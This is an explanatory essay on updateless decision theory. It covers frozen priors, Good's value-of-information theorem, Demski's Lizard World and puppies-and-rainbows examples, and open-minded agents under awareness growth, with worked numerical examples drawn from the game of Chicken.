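An updateless Alice can do better if she expects evidence about which predictor she faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a light by the road turns red before the game 80 percent of the time when the predictor is the always-daring type and 10 percent of the time when it is the ordinary type. Alice and the predictor both see the light, and neither can control it.

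At a prior of 0.05, the total probability of a red light is 0.135. The predictor is an always-daring one in about 30 percent of cases with a red light and about 1 percent of cases without one. Alice's best policy is to swerve when dared at if the light is red, and otherwise to dare regardless. Red-light cases contribute −1 × 0.135 to her expected payoff and the other cases contribute −10 × 0.01, for a total of −0.235. Daring regardless of the light would give her −0.5.

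The policy also protects Alice against the mistake in her prior. If the true p is 0.3, it gives her −0.91, compared with −3 if she dares regardless and −1 if she always swerves. It is the best policy for the true p too, so the mistake no longer lowers her payoff. She didn't need to revise the 5 percent, because her plan depended on the light and the ordinary predictor could see which part of the plan applied.

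The result would be different if the ordinary predictor could turn the light red at will. It would always do so, because a red light makes Alice swerve. The same policy would then be worth −1.09 by her prior, so she would do better to dare regardless of the light. Her response to a red light would now change the probability of seeing one, which is a cross-branch effect.

A frozen policy can therefore respond to any evidence the prior allowed for, but the agent must have judged correctly how reliable the evidence is and who can manipulate it. (If the prior had no place at all for lights or always-daring predictors, Alice would face a further problem, since she could not have planned for them.)

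### When free information does harm

According to a well-known theorem, free information never lowers expected utility, so ignoring evidence may seem irrational. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 work.

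An agent can choose an action a now, or it can first make a free observation, with possible results e, and then choose. The two options are worth

Choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) · E[U | a, e]

Looking first: Σ P(e) · max over a of E[U | a, e]

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best action for each result instead of settling on one action for all of them. Looking first can't be worse, because the agent could still take the same action after every result. For the woman with the umbrella, opening the curtains lowers her expected loss under her original prior by 0.44 units, from 1.5 to 1.06.

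The theorem measures the value of information by the agent's own prior, so it doesn't guarantee good results from a bad prior. Suppose a woman assigns rain a probability of 1 percent and would leave her umbrella at home whatever the sky looked like. She expects no benefit from opening the curtains, and she is right, because what she saw wouldn't change her decision.

Good's proof also relies on assumptions that can fail. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof assumes learning a fact doesn't change how good the actions are. This assumption fails when, for example, reading the plot summary of a crime novel spoils the suspense. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and maximize expected utility afterwards.

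The most important assumption for Alice is that P(e) is the same in both formulas. Suppose that there are no always-daring predictors and that Alice is an updateful agent who uses evidential reasoning. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor knows it, she can't see its move, but she treats her own choice as evidence of what it foresaw. She therefore values daring at 0 and swerving at −1, so she dares, and the predictor swerves. Without the blindfold, she gets −1 as before. Being able to see lowers her payoff by 1 unit because it raises the probability of the predictor daring from zero to one.

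Game theorists know that information can also hurt a player in games without perfect predictors. Wolpert, Olbrich and Jost (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is hurt by seeing the first player's move. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that such comparisons set the equilibrium of one game against that of another. Neyman argues that both situations should be part of a single larger game with incomplete information, and that if only one player becomes better informed in that game, that player cannot be worse off.

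Chicken illustrates this disagreement. Suppose p is 0.05 and the ordinary predictor believes that Alice is blindfolded and will dare. If she could secretly peek, she would still dare against the ordinary predictor but could swerve against the always-daring one, which would raise her expected payoff from −0.5 to −0.05. Peeking would hurt her only if the ordinary predictor anticipated how she would use the information, as a perfect predictor would.

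Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also argue that Good's theorem may be false. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, so that looking is rational if and only if it is a way to do this. Without some further condition, this advice would mislead Alice. If the question is whether the predictor will dare, making her act depend on the answer leads the predictor to dare.

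An updateless Alice doesn't need a blindfold if other agents respond only to how she would drive, not to whether she looks.

In an example from Schwarz, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if it expects you to check whether it is raining, and otherwise puts $2 in a white box. You may take one box, and the weather doesn't affect the money. Suppose you follow causal decision theory and initially think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which you value at $1. If you do check, you become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which you valued at only $0.50 beforehand. An updateless agent that trusts the predictor would not check either, since not checking brings $2 and checking brings $1. Looking does harm here even to an agent that could have ignored what it saw, because the predictor responds to the looking itself.

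### How often will the prior be wrong?

Good's theorem gives no reason to expect a frozen prior to be accurate where accuracy matters. In the 2024 essay that Yudkowsky criticized, Soto mainly argues that it often will not be. An updateless agent may gain in situations its prior judged correctly, but it may act very foolishly where its beliefs were wrong when it froze them. Soto thinks this danger is greatest in complex situations and in the distant future.

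Soto thinks an agent never knows enough to stop learning, because there is always more information and its usefulness is hard to judge beforehand. An agent that has thought about strategy for three seconds knows too little to commit itself for good. People today know much more, but Soto thinks their knowledge might still be nothing compared with the complexity of dealings between superintelligent machines.

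A defender might reply that the agent can allow for its own fallibility. Suppose Alice's best estimate of p is 0.05, but she thinks there is a one in three chance that p is really 0.3. Her overall probability of meeting an always-daring predictor is then about 13 percent, and she commits to swerving. Soto agrees that including such doubts in the prior improves matters. But a prior can include only so many doubts, and Soto thinks it will fall well short of what the agent would need to know to commit itself forever.

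By its own prior, an updateless agent can never expect to lose by following the policy that the prior ranks highest. If Alice had a reason to think her estimate was too low, her prior should already have contained a higher one. Soto's argument is therefore most useful to someone who is deciding whether to build or become an updateless agent, and who knows something about how such priors tend to go wrong. Its strength depends on how often agents make mistakes that put them on the harmful side of a threshold. Soto gives good reasons to expect such mistakes but doesn't estimate how common they are.

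Soto also compares updateless and updateful agents to gamblers. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on each favourable bet and is soon ruined, while one who follows the Kelly rule stakes only a fraction each time to maximize long-run growth, and tends to survive. Updateful agents may similarly last longer because they don't bet everything on their priors being right. However, Soto acknowledges that others may exploit updateful agents and take most of their resources.

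The comparison with gamblers is weaker than the main argument. If a crash were fatal, an Alice who dares regardless would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty encounters, even if she were right that p is 0.05. But −10 might then be far too small a penalty for crashing, and with a larger one, an updateless Alice would choose to swerve. The mistake would be in how she valued survival, not in freezing her prior.

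The danger from a bad prior also depends on when the agent freezes it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, which draws partly on conversations with researchers who work on the theory, reports that they disagree about how far back an agent should go. On the strongest view, the agent should keep even the commitments it would have made before it existed, in case somebody examined its program when deciding whether to create it. An agent that went back that far would take more cross-branch effects into account, but it would have to judge them by a prior with no information about the actual universe.

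The essay argues that freezing a prior is likely to amplify any problem with it. Evidence may eventually bring ordinary Bayesian agents with reasonable priors into agreement, but an updateless agent may keep following a policy that the evidence has discredited. An updateful agent that can rewrite its own program may also bind itself to a policy as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost nothing, and then be stuck with much the same mistakes.

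Waiting before freezing the prior would give the agent time to learn, but it would lose any strategic gains that depended on an earlier commitment. Starting with a very broad prior, which gives some weight to many kinds of world, does not easily solve the problem either, because *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that updateless agents do not by default learn which decision problem they face.

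## Can an agent with a fixed prior learn what kind of world it is in?

Abram Demski gave the argument for this in August 2024. An agent can't learn what kind of world it is in unless its prior is broad, but a broad prior may stop an updateless agent from acting on what it learns. Demski begins, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses its coin only once but comes back every week. Each week Omega applies the usual terms, $100 on heads against $1,000 on tails. (Demski's prize is $10,000.)

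The coin lands heads, and the updateless agent pays in the first week. In the second week, Omega explains that it is using the same toss and asks again. The agent's prior still gives tails a probability of one half, so paying is again worth $450 more than refusing. Each weekly payment adds $450 regardless of what the agent does in other weeks, so the best policy is to pay every time. If Omega keeps asking forever, the total is infinite unless the agent discounts later payments, as Demski assumes it does. With a discount of 0.1 percent a week, paying forever is worth $450,000 under the prior, though in the heads branch the agent loses the equivalent of $100,000.

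After a hundred weeks this agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing. If Omega had tossed a new coin every week, the agent would probably have collected around $50,000 by then and paid around $5,000. With a single coin, there are no later tosses to make up the loss. Demski expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of the coin.

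Several readers did not share this intuition. Wei Dai had no objection to the agent's behaviour. Another reader, assuming fifty more years of life, called the deal a pretty good bet. At $100 a week, the agent would pay $260,000 over fifty years if the coin landed heads, and would win $2.6 million if it landed tails. A third reader saw no difference between this case and one where Omega appears once and asks for a recurring payment. The agent learns nothing more about the coin after the first week, so anyone who accepts the reasoning that week has no new reason to reject it later. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

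### Lizard World

The stronger argument concerns how the agent came to know that it was dealing with Omega. A thought experiment usually supplies the prior, with probability one half for heads, one half for tails, and zero for anything else. A more realistic agent has had to gather enough evidence to be confident that Omega is honest and the game is as described. For an updateful agent that is enough, because the evidence leaves other possibilities with almost no weight. An updateless agent also needs a prior in which no other possibility gives it a reason to act differently, and Demski thinks it is unlikely to have one.

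To learn about many kinds of world, however, an agent must give some weight to all of them beforehand, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. The standard model is the Solomonoff prior, which gives weight to every world that a computer program could generate, including many strange ones, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs.

In Demski's example, the prior assigns a probability of one half each to Earth and Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy for other worlds is updateful. They must make an exception for their own offer, since responding to it from Earth is not updateful. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks it for $100.

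Let the lizards' reward be worth R dollars. By the prior, the two policies are worth

Pay Omega on Earth: 0.5 × $450 = $225

Refuse Omega on Earth: 0.5 × R

The agent therefore refuses whenever R is more than $450, even though it can see that it is on Earth and that no lizard will ever reward it. More generally, if Lizard World has probability p, the agent refuses when R exceeds $450 × (1 − p)/p. R has to be more than $44,550 if p is 1 percent, and more than about $450 million if p is one in a million.

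This is the same calculation as with No-mega, whose reward was fixed at $1,000. One could suppose that a more careful agent would have avoided the problem with No-mega, but Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and that a prior this broad includes such beings.

The lizards only deprive the agent of its strategic gain, but other imaginary beings could do more damage. Suppose the woman with the umbrella assigns 1 percent probability to a world whose inhabitants award 50 units of utility to anyone who would never carry an umbrella on Earth. On Earth, carrying it under dark clouds saves her an average of 0.44 units on a single morning. By her prior, that saving is worth 0.99 × 0.44, or about 0.44 units, and the imaginary award is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Because the award is worth more, she leaves the umbrella at home if she is updateless, even though she sees the dark clouds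 and knows that nobody will reward her.

### Imagined gods and opposite lizards

Dai doubted that this problem was unique to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might think it likely that a god who never intervenes in the world rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then never eat one. Dai asked why a reasonable prior would not solve both problems by giving such beings little weight.

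Demski replied that an updateless agent has the lizard problem as well as the apple problem, and that the remedies for the apple problem don't solve the lizard problem. One remedy is evidence. Suppose an updateful agent gives a probability of 1 percent to a god who would send a visible sign in half of all years. After ten years without a sign, the agent has lowered that probability to about 0.001 percent. But an updateless agent's prior weight on Lizard World stays fixed whatever evidence it sees. A trainer can also correct an updateful agent directly, by giving it feedback on how good its actions are expected to be, but this doesn't lower the prior weight of Lizard World either.

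The reply is less effective against Dai's own example. A god who never intervenes leaves no evidence, so an updateful agent that starts out believing in one may be stuck with the belief too. But the agent that avoids apples thinks the god may be real, whereas the agent that obeys the lizards knows it does not live in their world.

The disagreement over Demski's remaining remedy, a preference for simple hypotheses, is harder to settle. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?*, an agent with a broad prior would pay Omega because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers such as No-mega. One argument for this is that describing an anti-mugger requires describing the mugging too. If this makes the description 100 bits longer, a simplicity prior gives the anti-mugger 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight, and its reward would have to exceed $10³²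 to change the agent's policy.

Lizards may escape this penalty. As Demski pointed out, they might reward a general kind of behaviour across many worlds, so the hypothesis would not need to specify Earth. If utility has an upper limit, spreading the reward over many worlds leaves less for what the agent does on Earth, which reduces the problem somewhat. But the limit doesn't help if the lizards reward only agents that refuse such muggings in every other world.

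Another reader objected that for every lizard who rewards an action, there may be another who punishes it, so the lizards affect the agent's behaviour only if one side outweighs the other. Demski admitted overstating the case, but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out. The revised claim was that if an updateless agent has a broad prior that was not designed with this problem in mind, other possibilities will probably often influence it more than what it knows about its own branch.

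The cancelling would have to be quite precise. Suppose the prior gives 1 percent to lizards who reward refusing Omega and 0.9 percent to lizards who offer the same reward for paying. The reward needed to make the agent refuse rises from $44,550 to about $441,000, so the opposing lizards make the agent ten times harder to sway, but not immune. Nobody in the exchange showed which way a realistic broad prior would lean, or how far, so Demski's revised claim is a plausible conjecture about such priors.

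### Puppies and rainbows

Demski cares about this partly because people may one day have to choose a prior for a superintelligent machine. Suppose they have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the machine could find out. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the right prior, they would want the machine to learn which prior is right and act on it.

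One reader didn't see why this required any updating. In the reader's example, a machine can open one of two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and it can work out which is which. Opening one at random loses $4,950 on average, while working out the answer first gains $100, so an updateless machine would do that. Demski replied with an example in which finding out makes no difference, and developed it in a follow-up essay, *Geometric UDT*.

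In one example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, and a machine's prior gives each possibility a probability of one half. The machine will learn which is true within three seconds of being switched on. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If humans value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. The machine has four possible policies, and their expected utility depends on whether humans care only about their own world or equally about both.

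| Policy | Humans care about their own world | Humans care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If humans care only about their own world, the best policy is to look and then make what they value. It is worth 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. The machine never revises its prior, but it behaves exactly as if it had learned what humans want.

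In the other version, humans who love puppies also want puppies to exist in the world where humans love rainbows, and vice versa. Planning to make puppies in either world is then worth 45, which is half of 90, and planning to make rainbows in either world is worth 50, so the machine does best by making rainbows in both. It finds out within three seconds that humans love puppies, but still makes rainbows because the cross-branch effect outweighs what it has learned.

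Demski calls values that extend to a world that isn't real "nosy neighbors", and argues that they are hard to rule out. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and humans might care about the puppies in it. Caring about patterns that exist only in mathematics would also be enough, since mathematics includes a description of both worlds. The same effect can arise through beliefs, for instance if Omega creates or destroys puppies according to what it thinks would have happened in the rainbow world.

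Human values may well be of this kind. Someone who thinks torture is wrong usually thinks it would be wrong even in a world where everyone approved of it. Demski is therefore unwilling to give such values a probability of zero. One reader suggested instructing the machine to care only that its products in each world match the values it observes there. This would turn the second version of the problem back into the first, but it would ignore what the humans want for other worlds if their values do extend to those worlds.

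The result requires people to care a lot about the other world. If they give it a fraction k of the weight of their own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50k. Making what they value is still worth 95, so the machine ignores its evidence only if k is above 0.9. If puppies were harder to make and worth only 50, the threshold would fall to 0.5. The easier it is to make rainbows than puppies, the less people need to care about the other world to prevent the machine from learning.

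Another reader thought that always making rainbows is correct when humans care about both worlds equally. If it doesn't matter which world the machine is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds are the best description of what people want. But if people have true values but are unsure what they are, he argued, always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who love puppies. The reader answered that people who care about both worlds equally still get more expected value from rainbows. Demski concluded that they disagreed about whether one should always maximize expected utility by one's explicit estimates, even when another policy is known to serve one's true values better.

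But the policy of making what humans value doesn't always serve their true values better. If they value puppies, it yields 90 and always making rainbows yields 0. If they value rainbows, it yields 100 and always making rainbows yields 200, because humans also value the rainbows made in the other world. Making what humans value therefore guarantees at least 90, while always making rainbows is a gamble that averages 5 more than that policy. Many people would take the guarantee, but maximizing expected utility doesn't justify that choice, so the objection still applies to anyone who accepts expected utility as the standard. Demski's own remedy, which treats the hypotheses about human values as parties bargaining with one another, gives up maximizing expected utility under the original prior.

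### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two ways of stating what it would mean for an updateless agent to learn. Write P₀ for the prior the agent starts with, and Pₙ for the probabilities it would have after updating on its first n observations. The first condition, "learning-UDT", is that

for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ

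A reader asked why the agent could not agree with each Pₙ once and then move on. Demski explained that every decision from tₙ onwards has to be consistent with Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's later decisions must be the best ones by its original prior and also by each updated version. After some early exceptions, it is still an updateless agent with its original prior.

An agent can meet this condition if Omega tosses a new coin every week. Under P₀, the agent should pay whenever Omega asks. Updating on the first ten tosses doesn't change this for later tosses, because their results are still uncertain. The agent can't meet the condition if Omega tosses only one coin, because it should pay every week under P₀ but refuse under P₁, which takes account of the result. Lizard World causes a similar conflict if the lizards offer enough to outweigh everything Omega can offer on Earth.

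"Learning-UDT" therefore requires a prior that doesn't give significant weight to cross-branch effects that never stop mattering. The agent gives up some of the breadth that was supposed to let it learn about any world. Demski concedes that nothing in reality forbids the repeated mugging or Lizard World, and an imaginary critic in the 2024 essay complains that an agent with such a prior would be deluded. Demski leaves open whether anyone can construct a prior that meets the condition and is still rich enough for the agent to learn that it faces problems like counterfactual mugging. A contributor called Diffractor has made some progress on this problem.

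The other condition, "eventual learning", changes how the agent decides and leaves its prior alone:

at each time t the agent follows updateless decision theory with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound

The agent still judges policies by old probabilities, but how old they are can vary. Suppose it makes one observation a week and updates on each after exactly a year. When the mugging depends on a single coin toss, the agent pays $5,200 over 52 weeks, then stops because it has updated on heads. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never stops paying. In week 200 it judges by what it knew in week 148, which includes Omega's long record of honesty but not week 200's toss. It also stops obeying the lizards within a year of seeing that it is on Earth.

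How much the agent gains depends on the delay. With no delay, f(t) = t, the agent is completely updateful and refuses Omega even though it has met the condition. Demski intends a slower rate that lets the agent learn to pay when the coins are independent.

In exchange, the agent gives up dynamic consistency. In the first week of the mugging on a single coin, it expects, under its prior, to gain $450 more for each additional week if it pays forever rather than for a year. If it could rewrite its own program, it would want to remove the instruction to update. It also loses any strategic gain that depends on a commitment made longer ago than the delay. If the predictor in Chicken moves two years before Alice has to drive, she will have updated on its move by then, and her threat will no longer work.

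The imaginary critic objects that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that eventual learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski answers that a "prior reason" is not necessarily a "good reason". When philosophers set up a decision problem, they assume that the prior describes the situation correctly, so a reason based on it is a good one. An agent that is still learning can't assume this. The critic also says that any agent that updates will want to make itself updateless. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified. The theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched a year later weaken that reply, but they evaluate self-modification using the agent's own prior, so they don't show that the prior is worth keeping.

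Demski uses the eventual learning condition mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not propose it as a rule that every rational agent must obey. Yet the claim that an updateless agent "solves" counterfactual mugging depends on the agent having learned what problem it faces.

### Mistakes that nothing can undo

Demski compares "learning-UDT" with an assumption from learning theory, which studies agents that must learn by trial what kind of environment they are in. These agents may meet traps, which are mistakes that nothing can undo. A forager can find out whether an unfamiliar mushroom is safe by eating it, but if it is deadly, she can't use what she learns. If some environments contain deadly mushrooms and others contain only safe ones that look the same, no forager can be sure of doing well in all of them. To prove that an agent will learn, theorists therefore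 assume that there are no traps, though they don't have to believe this about the real world. Demski suggests studying updateless agents in the same way, by assuming a limit on how long one branch can go on affecting another.

One commenter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the comparison, that an agent cannot be perfectly updateless and also learn. Being careful about traps means relying on the prior, and a forager who never eats unfamiliar mushrooms will never discover the good ones. The conclusion is too strong in general, since an updateless agent learns well enough from Dai's urn, where there are no cross-branch effects. It is right about the mugging on a single coin, where an agent that learned would eventually stop paying.

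The comparison also makes the updateless agent look somewhat better than it should. The forager's caution protects her from a danger that may be real, while the agent on Earth gives up $450 of expected value for a reward in a world it knows it isn't in.

On the other hand, a limit on cross-branch effects may be easier to justify than the absence of traps. A trap such as a deadly mushroom kills the forager whatever the forager believes, but a cross-branch effect influences an agent only if the agent believes in it. Demski suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such effects at a time, so a limit of some kind might hold automatically. A reader added that an agent can't work out what the inhabitants of a vastly more complex world would want from it, so they have little reason to offer it rewards. Neither argument rules out Lizard World, whose inhabitants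 want something that any agent can understand.

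## What should the agent do when it discovers a possibility its prior left out?

The lizards cause trouble because the agent's prior includes them, but a prior can also cause trouble by leaving something out. If Alice gives the always-daring predictor, which dares whatever she does, a probability of 5 percent when the true figure is 30 percent, she has made a bad estimate. But she has thought about such predictors, so she can allow for error or make her plan depend on a light by the road. If she is unaware of such predictors, meaning that she has never conceived of one, she has no estimate to correct.

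Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, illustrate the difference between uncertainty and unawareness with the decision to have a child. Someone who doesn't know which of several experiences parenthood will bring is uncertain in the ordinary way. But a prospective parent may also never have imagined some of the possible experiences, such as a kind of tiredness in which one still functions reasonably well. Coming to conceive of such a possibility is awareness growth. An agent can't prepare for it by estimating more carefully, because she doesn't know which hypotheses she is missing. If she did, she could give them a little probability, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out about agents who experiment to learn what causes what.

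Unawareness does little harm to an updateful Alice, because she swerves once the predictor has dared, even if she can't explain why it did. An updateless Alice who knows only of ordinary predictors is certain that the predictor will swerve if her policy is to dare regardless. Her prior gives a crash under that policy probability zero, so the possibility doesn't count against it. If she gave the always-daring type 5 percent and stood to lose 1,000 units in a crash instead of 10, daring regardless would be worth −50, and she would plan to swerve. If she is unaware of the type, daring regardless is worth 0 to her whether a crash would lose her 10 units or 1,000.

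In other cases the plan may be impossible to follow. Macé and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a rule forbidding the action its plan prescribes, as a player might in the middle of a board game. They don't think this is a serious problem, since the agent could follow the closest policy the rule allows, or rethink its plan only in such cases. Alice's plan is more dangerous because she can still carry it out.

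### Leaving room for the unknown

Alice could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that catch-alls are well defined. To understand "everything else", an agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those it can't describe. They accept that people can hold beliefs this vague, but aren't convinced that rationality requires them. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and describes awareness growth as an increase in a person's capacity to tell possibilities apart.

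Alice would also have to judge how well each policy does in cases she can't describe. In their 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she defer to a version of herself who is more aware but otherwise the same. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the values she might then give to a policy's outcome in the catch-all case. Its value to her now should be

v = Σ P(vᵢ) · vᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 60 percent chance she would come to value daring regardless at −10 in the unforeseen cases, and a 40 percent chance she would value it at 0. She should now value it at −6 in those cases. If swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 in every case, she should commit to daring only if the catch-all's probability is below one sixth. The formula assumes that she expects her values to change but not her probabilities, and Steele and Stefánsson concede that the principle behind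 it may rarely apply.

A catch-all can make Alice more cautious before the game, but it doesn't settle what she should do once she has thought of the always-daring predictor specifically. She could keep the plan she made when she knew less, or ask what she would have planned if she had thought of this predictor from the start.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, but they consider closed-mindedness clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important.

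An open-minded agent revises its prior to the one it should have had at "time 0", given everything it can now conceive of. Time 0 is the moment whose point of view the agent adopted when it became updateless. The agent then follows the policy that is best according to the revised prior, choosing only among policies that match its past actions, since it can't undo those.

Constructing a new prior in this way is different from updating. When the predictor dares, Alice learns that always-daring predictors are possible and that this predictor has dared. She uses the first fact to construct her new prior but doesn't condition on the second, so when she evaluates a policy under the new prior, she still counts what it would earn if the predictor had swerved.

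In the version of Chicken that Macé and colleagues use, Alice at first knows only of the ordinary predictor and plans to dare whatever it does. The predictor dares, which she had thought impossible. They suppose that this makes her think of a predictor that always dares, though it might also make her wonder whether her senses had deceived her. If she decides that she should have given each type a probability of one half, daring regardless is worth

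0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5

Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against either type, so she swerves.

An open-minded Alice doesn't always swerve. If she decides that she should have given the new type a prior probability of only 5 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold, she drives on. She then behaves like a closed-minded Alice and crashes if the predictor is always daring.

Macé and colleagues call the even odds unrealistic. They suggest it would be better to consider which evolutionary processes might have shaped the predictor's reasoning, and how often those processes produce a predictor that always dares. They also think the problem is more likely to arise in bargaining than in Chicken. In bargaining, the other side may have committed for reasons of fairness that the agent had never thought of.

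### Exploiting an open mind

The ordinary predictor foresees what Alice would do in each state of awareness, including one she hasn't reached. If she would dare even after thinking of the always-daring type, the predictor swerves and she never thinks of it. But if thinking of it would make her swerve, the predictor dares so that she will think of it, and she swerves.

| Alice's response once she is aware | Against the ordinary predictor | Against the always-daring predictor | Average at even odds |
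|---|---|---|---|
| Dare (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve (open-minded) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if two conditions hold for some prior and some type of adversary:

1. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that adversary, the policies that are now best for the agent have a strictly lower expected utility than those that were best before the discovery, when the agent evaluates both in its new state of awareness.

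Alice meets both conditions at even odds. The ordinary predictor does best by daring, which makes Alice aware of the other type. Her new policy then gets −1 against the ordinary predictor, while her old one would have got 0.

The game also proves their main result, that an agent can't always be both immune to this exploitation and optimal by its revised prior. At even odds, swerving is the only optimal response, but the only policy that protects her from exploitation and fits her original plan is to dare regardless. The same conflict can arise elsewhere if an adversary benefits from telling the agent something that changes its mind. The new policy may do worse against that adversary but better on average across all those the agent might have met.

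Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. An "ex-ante optimal" agent follows the best available policy under its revised prior, even if others can exploit this. An "unexploitable" agent does the same unless changing its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only policies that were acceptable before the discovery. At even odds, an unexploitable Alice drives on, although she values driving on at −5 and swerving at −1. She crashes if the predictor is the always-daring type, even though she understands the danger.

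They prefer the exploitable version and think the other puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts that she should have started with even odds, she must also accept that swerving is the better policy. An Alice who had known about both types from the beginning and given them even odds would also have swerved, and the ordinary predictor would have dared against her too. By this standard, the open-minded Alice who is exploited does no worse than she would have with full awareness.

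One reader asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten someone because they know that person gives in. But if the objection is to giving in at all, it is too strong, because it would require Alice to drive on even if nearly every predictor she might meet would drive on no matter what she did.

A better objection is that even odds may be a poor estimate, and one that benefits the predictor. If only 1 percent of predictors always dare, a closed-minded Alice gets −0.1 on average, while an open-minded Alice who settles on even odds gets −1. The ordinary predictor gains by making her think of the always-daring type but has no reason to bring up anything that would encourage her to stand firm.

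Models of communication include similar possibilities. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) points out that disclosure can make people aware of new possibilities as well as inform them, so their behaviour may change in subtle ways. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the receiver of a message doesn't suspect that her picture of the world is incomplete, and she first tries to expand it to fit what the sender shows her. Alice is better off than this receiver if she can judge how common always-daring predictors are before she gives them any weight.

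### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities after awareness growth in 2013. They called it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible hypotheses that the agent already knew about, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, the rule requires that

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

When an agent adds a new possibility, reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, just as conditionalization keeps the ratios between those that remain after others are removed. Suppose the woman with the umbrella had considered only rain, at 30 percent, and dry weather, at 70 percent. She then realizes it might snow and gives snow 10 percent. Under this rule, she lowers rain to 27 percent and dry weather to 63 percent, which preserves their ratio of three to seven.

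The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get, which Alice needs to know. She had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so she has no ratios to preserve. She can give the always-daring type 5 percent or 50 percent without breaking the rule, but she will drive on at 5 percent and swerve at 50 percent.

The rule can also be wrong about the old hypotheses. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses has changed. A defender of the rule might split the episode into two steps,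 a first that obeys it and a second that changes the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps to explain the second.

Something similar could happen to Alice if she had known about two types of predictor, the ordinary one and a timid one that always swerves. Learning of a third type that always dares might convince her that fixed behaviour is more common than she had thought, which would give her reason to raise the probability of the timid type relative to the ordinary one.

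Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old hypotheses. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) uses two cases with the same structure to argue that no formal restriction of this kind will work.

- **The other tenant.** You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is one half. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant.
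- **The other tails.** Somebody is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and lion each have a probability of one half. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

Preserving every ratio would give the second tenant and Stonehenge a probability of zero. In the flat, the natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of a tenant rise, to two thirds if all three people are equally likely. With the coin, heads and tails should stay equal and only the lion should lose probability. Mahtani tested an earlier formal restriction by Steele and Stefánsson, which allows the natural response in the flat but fails with the coin. It keeps heads and lion equal, so if Stonehenge gets 20 percent, heads and lion get 40 percent each, and the probability that a fair coin lands tails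 becomes 60 percent.

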